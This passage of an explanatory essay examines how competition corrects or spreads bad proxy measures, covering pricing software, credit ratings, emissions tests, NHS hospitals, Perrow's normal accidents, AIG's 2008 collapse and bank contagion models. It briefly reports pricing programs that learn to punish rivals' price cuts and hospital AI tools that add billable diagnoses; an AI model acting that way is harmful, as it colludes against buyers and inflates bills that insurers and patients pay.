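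Legal challenges to shared pricing software have had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the hotel case, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by independently licensing the same software. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old. Older data makes it harder for landlords to match one another's rents quickly.

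Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a scheme to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. New York has banned software that collects data from several landlords and uses it to recommend their rents.

None of these rules would clearly cover two petrol stations that buy separate programs and let each learn to match the other's price cuts. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such a test has to run for many rounds, because in any single round a program that answers a cut with its own looks just like a seller competing hard.

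## When competition corrects a bad proxy and when it spreads it

Pricing programs do harm by weakening competition, but where competition is strong, it may correct bad proxies of every kind. A lender that trusts a misleading credit score turns away people who would have repaid. A rival that looks more carefully lends to them at a profit, and the first lender eventually has to change its methods or close. If customers choose the institutions that best serve the goal, bad proxies disappear without anyone planning it.

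Many employers pay flat wages instead of rewarding measured performance. Economists often explain this by saying that the measures are poor and that firms which paid for poor measures lost out to competitors. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, doubts that this argument extends to whole systems. Market competition can penalize a firm for using a bad internal measure. But the market ranks firms by profit, which is also a proxy, and it is unclear what higher level of selection would correct the market itself.

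### Practices as directions

Braganza's model treats each way of working, or practice, as a direction on a flat surface. One axis points towards a higher proxy score and the other towards the goal, with an angle γ between them. The cosine of γ measures how much the proxy reveals about the goal. It is 1 when the axes coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they are further apart. An agent that puts effort e into a practice at an angle θ from the proxy axis produces:

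proxy score = e × cos θ

goal value = e × cos(γ − θ)

Suppose hospitals compete on the number of patients they treat, and each puts in an effort of 10. If the angle between treating more patients and improving their health is 45°, the cosine is 0.71. A hospital that pursues only patient numbers then scores 10 and still adds 7.1 to patients' health, while one that pursues only health adds 10 but scores 7.1. If the angle is 120°, perhaps because the easiest way to treat more patients is to perform needless operations, the cosine is −0.5. The hospital that pursues numbers then scores 10 but takes 5 away from patients' health, while the one that pursues health adds 10 and scores −5.

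In each round, agents choose their effort by weighing its burden, e² divided by their talent, against two rewards. The first comes from competition. A survival line separates winners from losers, and at a competition level of 0.9, only the top tenth of scores are above it. Agents mind falling short of the line more than twice as much as they enjoy clearing it by the same distance. The second reward is an inner motive, worth g for each unit of goal value. Some agents below the line, chosen at random, then lose their places, and each replacement copies a randomly chosen winner's practice with a small change, typically about 2°.

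When agents lack the inner motive, their practices drift towards the proxy axis, and fiercer competition speeds up the drift. Some talented agents fall below the line even though they contribute more to the goal than many winners. At 45°, performance on the goal over 100 rounds was best when about 60 percent of agents were below the line. Agents put in less effort when competition was weaker, and many gave up when it was stronger.

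With a moderate motive (g = 1), the drift stopped before reaching the proxy axis. In runs of 10,000 rounds, it stopped at about the same place however fierce the competition was. Agents whose practices did little for the goal got less satisfaction from their work, so they tended to work too little to survive.

In a simplified version, suppose talent is 10 and every unit of proxy score is worth 1 to the agent, wherever the survival line is. With g = 1, the best effort is 5 × (cos θ + cos(γ − θ)). Multiplying this by cos θ gives the proxy score, which is highest when θ is a quarter of γ, so the drift stops there. Without the motive, the best effort is 5 × cos θ and the score is highest on the proxy axis itself.

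| Angle between proxy and goal | Inner motive | Highest-scoring practice | Proxy score | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | none | 0° | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 45° | g = 1 | 11° | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 120° | none | 0° | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| 120° | g = 1 | 30° | 3.8 | 0 |

At 120° the drift stops exactly where the agents' work neither helps nor harms the goal. The motive prevents the harm but also lowers the proxy score, so an observer who trusted the proxy would think the motive had done damage. Braganza's full simulations show the same effect with bad proxies. Agents stopped about twice as far from the proxy axis when Braganza let them choose their practices as well as their effort. The simplified version also doubles the distance, from a quarter of γ to half.

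Braganza's simulations give every agent the same motive. Judging by the simplified version, the result of letting in newcomers who lack it would depend on the proxy. At 45°, an agent without the motive scores at most 5.0 and loses to rivals with it, who score 8.9. At 120°, the agent without it wins, with 5.0 against 3.8. So an inner motive helps agents compete when the proxy is fairly good and handicaps them when the proxy is harmful, which is when the goal most needs protection. Thanassoulis (2022) is more hopeful about conscience. In his model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche.

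### Laboratories selected by output

Braganza built on an earlier model whose agents have no inner motive. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a power W, its chance of detecting a real effect, and spends an effort e, between 1 and 100, on avoiding mistakes. Its chance of reporting an effect when none exists is W/(1 + (1 − W)e), and its chance of starting a new study in any round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones.

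With power fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following output over 100 rounds:

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, but readers can't tell them from the 60 false ones. After each round, the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories closes. The most successful of another ten founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Effort therefore falls over generations, although no scientist decides to be careless.

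Much of the careless laboratory's advantage comes from journals not publishing every result. If they did, it would have only 1.6 times as many papers as the careful one.

Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication could stop the decline. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories always escaped checking, and those rose to the top.

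Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, laboratories at first turn almost entirely to replications, which are easy to publish. As their effort falls, sloppy new research becomes more rewarding than replication, and they switch back. The chance of a false positive still rises to 0.67, so the original conclusion holds.

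A successful rebuild confirms the model's logic but doesn't show that the model is realistic. Smaldino and McElreath offer modest field evidence that is consistent with it. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011, average statistical power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and did not improve, despite decades of advice to raise it.

### Raters and inspectors with more rivals

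Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Their rival Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to measure how competition affected the two older agencies' ratings.

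When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies rated about one firm in five a notch higher. Their ratings also became less informative. Firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch expanded most where firms were hard to judge. Fitch's growth also did not follow profits or borrowing. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and the statistical evidence for it weakened.

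Becker and Milbourn argue that agencies rate accurately to protect the future profits a good reputation brings, and that competition reduces those profits. Bond issuers pay for the ratings, and many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature, so an agency can please issuers long before anyone can show that its ratings were wrong. But they also cite a study in which going from one agency to two improved the quality of insurers' ratings, and they think reputation is best at keeping ratings accurate when competition is modest.

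Competition also affected the CDO ratings in the mortgage chain. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared two explanations for inflated ratings. In rating shopping, agencies judge honestly and issuers publish only the most favourable opinions. In catering, agencies bend their own standards to win business. If shopping alone explained the inflation, slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than slices rated AAA by only one. In data on 2,790 CDOs, slices with both ratings defaulted more often.

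The economists had both agencies' assumptions for 724 CDOs. On average, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30 percent, and their assumed default correlations differed by 58 percent. Yet the two agencies typically approved AAA slices of the same size. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 4 percent beyond what its own model allowed. S&P's later downgrades of the deals it had first judged riskier were larger than Moody's, so its original doubts were well founded. Matching a competitor gives a motive for the upward adjustments that Griffin and Tang had found at one agency but could not explain.

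Inspectors can face the same pressure. New York State sets the price that private garages charge for emissions tests, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and company depots from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles led a garage to pass about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed, after adjusting for the cars' age, mileage, make and model.

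Other features of the data suggest that competition was the cause. Depots that tested only their own fleets did not become more lenient when other testers were nearby. Among garages open to the public, new ones were more lenient than established ones. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Garages had a financial reason to pass cars, since drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

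The effect of one extra rival is small compared with the overall amount of cheating. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20 and 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. But a market's effect on air quality depends on total cheating, and Bennett and colleagues found that leniency kept rising up to the sixth nearby competitor. Competition may have a similar effect on carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among them to more cheating on emissions.

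### Three results from English hospitals

In 2006 England's NHS began offering patients a choice of five hospitals and paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Patients also got information on waiting times and quality. Economic theory predicts that hospitals will then compete on quality if the fixed price is more than the cost of treating one more patient.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 160 hospitals before and after the reform. Before it, heart-attack death rates were higher in areas where patients had more hospitals within reach. Afterwards, they were lower in those areas. A 10 percent increase in market concentration, meaning less competition, raised the heart-attack death rate by 2.46 percent, or roughly one extra death a year at an average hospital. Hospitals that faced more competition did not spend more, and better hospitals gained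 more patients than worse ones.

Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so their death rate serves here as a proxy for the general quality of care. For patients who do choose, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the same reform, hospitals with more rivals gave worse care for hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They suggest that the fixed prices made hospitals lose more money on these operations, which would give them little reason to attract patients by doing good work.

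In an earlier experiment in the 1990s, local health authorities bought care from competing hospitals. They negotiated both price and quality but had very little information on quality. Burgess, Gossage and Propper found in *Competition and Quality* that more competition appeared to go with worse care, as measured by deaths after heart attacks.

### Who chooses, and what they can see

In these cases, competition mostly gave choosers more of what they wanted and could observe. It served the goal when choosers wanted the goal and could recognize it.

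| Market | Who chooses | What the chooser can observe in time | Who bears the loss | What more competition brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | Bond issuers | The rating | Investors | Higher, less accurate ratings |
| Emissions tests | Car owners | Pass or fail | Everyone who breathes the air | More undeserved passes |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Local health authorities | Mostly price | Patients | Apparently worse care |
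| English hospitals, after 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Waiting times and some quality data | Patients | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee care |
| Stock forecasts | Investors | Forecasts against results | Investors | Less optimistic bias |

The last row comes from research on stock analysts that Becker and Milbourn contrast with their own results. The investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and most of the forecasts are for the near future.

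Car owners learn their emissions test results at once, but they want a pass and other people breathe the exhaust, so faster or clearer information would not make the market more honest. Patients, by contrast, are themselves harmed by bad care, but they cannot avoid it without knowing which hospitals are bad.

Competition can remove a bad proxy only if somebody is still using a better one when the bad one's errors are discovered. The longer that takes, the more likely it is that careful firms will have been driven out. Suppose a lax inspector takes a tenth of a strict rival's remaining customers every year until its mistakes come to light. If that takes one year, the strict firm still has 90 percent of its customers and can win back the rest. If it takes ten years, the strict firm has 35 percent left, and it may have closed or lowered its standards by then.

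### Auditors and short sellers

Outside checkers can supply information that choosers lack, but an auditor whom the audited company selects and pays faces much the same pressure as an emissions garage. Griffin and colleagues cite a study that found lower audit quality where an audit firm had a close competitor. New York's garages are also outside checkers, and the state has to check them. In 2010 it did nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 garages' inspection licences and suspended 109. The state's auditors do not need the garages' business, but garages gave the lenient tests in Bennett and colleagues' data while this system was operating.

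Checkers have better incentives when the people who rely on their work pay for it. Rating agencies once charged investors, and Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that issuers began to pay in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without buying it. Griffin and colleagues cite evidence that S&P's corporate ratings improved when they faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. They also report that when a company loses one of the stock analysts who follow it, its credit rating rises by about half a notch, which suggests that independent analysts restrain the agencies. Few analysts covered CDOs, so this restraint was weakest for the securities with the least accurate ratings.

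Short sellers borrow a security, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, so they can profit from finding an inflated number without the goodwill of whoever produced it. But they need something to trade, and nobody can sell short an emissions certificate or a hospital's waiting times. They also have to pay to keep a bet open. If that costs 2 percent of the bet's size each year and the error takes eight years to surface, a short seller who is right must first pay 16 percent of the bet's size and persuade investors to accept eight years of losses.

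Bets against an error can even help it grow. Sceptics who bought credit default swaps against BBB mortgage slices were right, but until the defaults came, CDO builders used those swaps to create new CDOs with more AAA ratings.

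## Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Rivals, auditors and short sellers can correct a bad proxy only if they have time to act before the damage spreads. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems that leave too little time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that the way some technologies' parts connect makes serious accidents inevitable, however well people run them. He called such accidents normal for that reason, even if they are rare.

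### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow sorted systems by how failures interact and by how fast they spread. Interactions are linear if failures follow an expected sequence, as when a breakdown on an assembly line stops the next station. They are complex if separate failures combine in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Coupling is tight if a failure in one part quickly affects the others. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of Perrow's book, gives four marks of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack.

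| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | Research and development firms |

Normal accidents belong to systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. A research firm is complex enough to produce surprises, but it is loosely coupled, so its staff have time to improvise. Failures in a dam can spread quickly because it is tightly coupled, but its interactions are predictable enough for engineers to plan for the ways it might fail.

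Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked and caused a false signal. The emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow. A relief valve then opened, as it should, and stuck. All this happened within 13 seconds. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. The operators depended on this light as a proxy for the valve's position, but it registered only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the reactor's cooling water.

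Perrow thought accidents involving unforeseen interactions were a small minority. He estimated that American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents, and that only 5 to 10 percent of those accidents involved such interactions.

The same two dimensions apply to metrics. A metric is tightly coupled if a change in it triggers action automatically, quickly and without slack. A journal's impact factor is loosely coupled to hiring, because a committee can take months to decide and may ignore it. A minimum credit score in lending software is tightly coupled, but each refusal affects one applicant, so the interactions are mostly linear. A credit rating that many contracts refer to can be both tightly coupled and interactively complex.

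### AIG in September 2008

The American insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps that protected banks against losses on CDOs. The contracts required AIG to post collateral, cash that the banks held as security, if the CDOs lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. The rating was a proxy for AIG's ability to pay.

By 12 September 2008 customers had demanded $23.4 billion and AIG had paid $18.9 billion. According to the FCIC, Standard & Poor's and Moody's warned that day that they might downgrade the company, which would bring new collateral calls and oblige AIG to honour guarantees it had written on short-term debt. HuffPost reports that Fitch cut AIG's rating at about 6:40 on the evening of Monday 15 September, and that Standard & Poor's and Moody's followed within hours. The downgrades required AIG to post another $14.5 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A Look Back at the AIG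 Meltdown*. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported that AIG expected the demands to arrive the next day, and that the Federal Reserve then provided up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80 percent of the company.

The link between AIG's credit rating and its collateral payments had all four marks of tight coupling. AIG could not delay the payments, the contracts fixed what followed a downgrade, only collateral would meet their terms, and AIG had run out of spare cash. The link was also a loop, because paying out cash weakened AIG, which justified a lower rating, which required more cash. No party had to push hard on its own measure. Each customer wanted security from a weakening company, and each agency lowered a rating that had become too high.

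AIG's position was interactively complex as well. Its life insurance companies lent out securities in exchange for cash collateral, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities and CDOs. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the losses at more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion on the securities lending. The same fall in house prices hit both businesses, though they had looked separate, and both needed cash at once. Elsewhere, downgrades of bond insurers lowered the ratings of the securities they had insured. Banks then needed more capital to hold those securities, and money market funds that could own only highly rated assets had to sell them.

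Tight coupling explains only part of AIG's collapse. The company had real losses of about $50 billion, so slower contracts would have given it more time but not made it healthy. They might have allowed a more orderly rescue, though. According to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), the government eventually authorized $182.3 billion in aid, and officials said they aimed to avert a disorderly failure.

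### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a failure that passes from one institution to the next. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. The expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

if R is below 1. The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. From R = 1 the sum has no limit, and a real cascade stops only when it runs out of institutions or someone intervenes. This is the formula behind the seven banks with a loop gain of 0.9, whose scores settled at ten times the level their data supported.

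R is the number of partners an institution has, multiplied by the chance that its failure brings down a given partner. With 20 partners, R is 0.9 if that chance is 4.5 percent and 1.1 if it is 5.5 percent. Each partner would barely notice a rise of one percentage point in its own risk, but that rise takes the system past the threshold of R = 1.

Even then, most failures would stay small. If the number of failures that each one causes varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), only about 18 percent of initial failures grow into large cascades, and the rest die out by chance. A regulator who had watched four banks fail without wider consequences could easily conclude that the system was safe.

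R depends on how fast failures spread. Suppose each failure would cause 1.2 more on average if nobody intervened, so R is 1.2. If managers have a few days to respond, they can prevent half of those further failures. R then falls to 0.6, and the expected total is 2.5 failures. If the failures spread overnight, managers can't prevent any of them and R stays at 1.2.

### Dense links make contagion rare but wide

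Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, its lenders lose money. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 identical banks with random loans between them. Each bank had 20 percent of its assets in loans to other banks, spread evenly over its borrowers, and a capital buffer of 4 percent. They wiped out one random bank's outside assets and assumed that its lenders recovered nothing.

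A bank that has lent to four others loses 5 percent of its assets if one of them fails, which is more than its buffer. A bank that has lent to ten loses 2 percent and survives. More links therefore expose a bank to more failures but make each one less harmful. In the early steps of a cascade, R is the average number of further banks that each failure brings down. For these random networks, Gai and Kapadia's formula gives the following values, if a bank fails once its losses reach its buffer:

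| Average number of borrowers per bank | R with a 3% buffer | R with a 4% buffer | R with a 5% buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the simulations with a 4 percent buffer, contagion was most likely when banks had three or four borrowers on average. At that level, about 80 percent of initial failures brought down more than 5 percent of the system. When banks averaged more than eight borrowers, contagion occurred at most five times in 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time.

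Total collapse is possible there even though R starts below 1, because R can rise as failures weaken the surviving banks. A few weakly protected banks may happen to lend to one another and fail together. Some stronger banks then have two failed borrowers instead of one, which is enough to wipe out the 4 percent buffer of a bank with ten borrowers.

Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile. Shocks of the same size can have very different results depending on where they land, so surviving past shocks is weak evidence that the system will survive the next one. The table also shows how a recession can make a system vulnerable to collapse without causing any failure itself. If losses reduce every bank's buffer from 4 to 3 percent, R at eight borrowers rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

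### Dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the best network depends on the size of the shock. In their model, each bank owes money to other banks and to senior creditors, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. The critical shock size is the total cash that all the banks, if healthy, would have left after paying their senior creditors.

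Suppose ten banks have $1 billion of spare cash each, so the threshold is $10 billion, and their debts to one another are large. One bank loses $8 billion. If all ten lend equally to one another, that bank absorbs $1 billion and fails, and the other nine lose about $0.8 billion each and survive. If the ten instead form two separate groups of five, the failed bank's four partners would have to absorb $1.75 billion each, so all five fail.

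A loss of $12 billion reverses the comparison. In the fully connected system, the other nine banks lose about $1.2 billion each, and all ten fail. With two groups, five banks fail and five are untouched, but depositors lose $7 billion, compared with $2 billion in the connected system. Below the threshold, a ring in which every bank borrows from a single neighbour is the most fragile network. Above it, the ring and the fully connected network are equally bad, and networks with weakly linked parts do better.

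Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that increasing all the debts between banks in proportion makes the system more fragile, however the banks are connected. In the years before a crisis, lenders might see only the small shocks that dense links absorb, and so have good reason to add more links.

Both models leave out much about real banks. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) notes that banks differ greatly in size and number of links. Uneven networks withstand the failure of a random bank better, but they are more fragile if the most connected bank fails. Studies that Gai and Kapadia cite found limited scope for contagion from one bank's failure in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. *Understanding Financial Contagion* also discusses whether loans between banks matter as much as researchers first thought, and describes a second channel, in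 which institutions own the same assets and lose money together when prices fall. AIG's two businesses fit that second channel better than a chain of unpaid loans.

### Two objections to normal accidents

Perrow thought organizations could not manage systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complex interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement while tight coupling requires central control. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and some nuclear plants, which run dangerous systems with very few disasters. These organizations train constantly and let authority shift between central control and people on the spot. An aircraft carrier's crew follows strict central routines, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop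 a landing.

This is good evidence that management can make normal accidents much rarer, but it applies less well to linked institutions. A carrier has one commander, and everyone aboard can see the danger and shares it. AIG, its customers and the rating agencies had no common commander, never rehearsed a downgrade together and would each have gained by acting before the others.

Perrow himself raised the other objection in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), arguing that the financial crisis did not fit his theory. He accepted that the system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed powerful people who knew the risks they were imposing on their firms, clients and the public. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". Two other papers disagree. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) treats unusually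 high mortgage defaults as the component failure that set off a system accident. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) also uses the term, but adds that political, regulatory and organizational decisions created the conditions for it.

The dispute is about what people knew, which probably differed along the chain. Lenders who recorded false incomes knew what they were doing. McDonald and Paulson find that AIG apparently made its bets because it believed the securities would not default, which fits an honest mistake better. Coupling made the damage larger on either account, but if Perrow is right, looser coupling would have limited the harm without removing its cause.

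His theory is also hard to test. After any disaster, an investigator can find connections that nobody had foreseen, and a complex system without accidents may just have been lucky.

### AI financing in 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales are a proxy for demand, but some of those sales are paid for with its own money. The Bank warns that such financing is deepening the connections across the financial system, so that stress in one area is more likely to reach another.

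The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that the companies' total exposure of just over $4 trillion includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt. The $4 trillion figure is not a forecast of losses.

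"Complex" and "opaque" closely match Perrow's dimension of interactive complexity. The evidence on coupling is less clear. The owner of a ten-year bond has no right to demand the money back after a bad quarter, so long-term debt leaves time to adjust. The links are tighter where investors have borrowed against their holdings and must add collateral when prices fall, or where a contract requires payment after a downgrade, as AIG's did. The $4 trillion total is little guide to how many such clauses it contains.

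The Bank of England reports that hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields in 2026, but had limited effects on other markets, including British government bonds. It also reports that institutions are increasingly connected outside finance because they depend on the same AI technologies and providers.

### Five outages in a week

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Flights across the United States stopped for hours. People online suspected a cyberattack or a single hidden cause, but the government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

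A cluster like this can arise by chance. Suppose a hundred organizations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one such outage a year. If the outages are independent, a typical year will have two or three weeks with five or more of them, and people tend to remember those weeks.

The outages could also have had a shared cause. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the pressure on organizations to quickly patch the security flaws that AI tools are finding, and hurried patches can cause faults of their own. If this pressure contributed to several outages, cutting the connections between the organizations would not have helped, because no outage caused another. Slower, better-tested updates might have helped, but they would have left known flaws open for longer. The official statements came within days, so later investigations could still find a link, but the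 cluster by itself is very weak evidence of tight coupling.

### What buffers, delays and breaks cost

Raising buffers works best near the threshold. In Gai and Kapadia's networks with six borrowers per bank, raising the buffer from 4 to 5 percent lowers R from 1.7 to 0.9. With two borrowers per bank, R is still 1.7 after the same increase, well above the threshold. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) finds that in highly connected networks, raising buffers at only a few big banks can greatly reduce the chance of contagion, which is cheaper than raising them at every bank.

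Banks can lend less when they must hold more capital, so the Bank of England has to weigh stability against lending. On 3 November 2026 its Financial Policy Committee said that the chance of linked shocks had risen and kept the 2 percent buffer banks hold for bad times, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The same month it announced lower capital requirements that could expand lending capacity by £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). The lower requirements will do little harm to stability if British banks are far from the threshold, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

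Delays give people time to find cash, buyers or mistakes, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. They help most when a sound institution is short of cash. If AIG's contracts had allowed 30 days before collateral was due, AIG could have sold assets or negotiated, but its customers would have spent those 30 days exposed to a company that had lost about $50 billion. They would probably have charged more for that risk, or demanded collateral earlier, while AIG's rating was still high. Smaller payments at each step down in the rating would add up to the same total, but they would avoid a sudden demand for $14.5 billion without leaving customers unprotected.

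Breaks limit how far a failure can travel. The Dodd-Frank Act limits how much a large financial firm may have at stake with any single counterparty, so that one counterparty's failure cannot bring the firm down. In the example of the ten banks, dividing the system in two saved five banks when the loss was $12 billion, but caused four more to fail when it was $8 billion. Breaks therefore reduce the damage in rare large crises but add to it in ordinary ones.

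Safeguards can also add to the complexity they are meant to control. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of sheet metal that a safety committee had insisted on came loose, blocked the coolant and let some of the fuel melt. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that backup systems can make an organization less reliable in three ways: they create new interactions, they let each worker assume that someone else is checking, and they encourage managers to run everything faster. A bank has the third problem when it treats a larger buffer as permission to take more risk.

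## Loss of human judgment where organizations' AI systems meet

A person who reviews another organization's work before acting on it adds slack at the handoff, the point where one organization's output becomes another's input. In September 1960, for example, the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Drugs were then approved automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety weak and kept returning the application as incomplete. She noticed a doctor's letter in a British journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she knew from her wartime research that a rabbit embryo could not break down a drug that its mother could. Merrell contacted her about 50 times, but she did not give way. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children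 in other countries.

Kelsey spotted something odd, doubted the sender, refused, and used knowledge that no form required. Checking that every field is complete does none of this, and neither does scoring how closely an application resembles past successes. People at handoffs are slow and expensive, and most are less careful than Kelsey. But removing them also loses what they knew, as happened when lenders stopped interviewing mortgage applicants. If both sides automate, the sender's software can also adapt to whatever the receiver's software accepts.

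### Medical claims

American insurers usually pay a hospital for an inpatient stay according to the diagnoses on the claim, and a complication raises the payment. The diagnosis codes are a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Hospitals now use AI tools that turn conversations with patients into notes, and others that search the notes for more diagnoses to bill. Insurers use AI to judge claims and to decide on prior authorization, the approval that many treatments need in advance. According to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), 44 percent of the large insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for claims and 37 percent for prior authorization. The hospital's tools raise what it can bill, the insurer's tools lower what it pays, and neither side earns extra for an accurate bill.

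Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, studied claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from 2022 to 2025, including claims for anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity stays, while the share of stays with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis stayed at about 8 percent. The fast-growing hospitals may have begun by correcting an undercount, but they ended well above the others.

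Transfusions are a rough check, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron. An audit at one hospital system is stronger evidence, since fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. But an insurer ran the audit, and the hospital system was one of the largest outliers in the country. Wennberg and colleagues also work for a company that analyses data for Blue Cross insurers, and they infer AI's role only from the timing.

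The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients have become older and sicker and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. That probably explains some of the national trend. It explains less well why the share of stays coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points in the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals and by 4 points in the others, though selecting hospitals this way guarantees some gap. The association also accuses some insurers of using software to cut payments for complex visits without reading the medical records. It points out that insurers describe their members as sicker when this raises the insurers' income, and cites a federal advisory body's finding that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

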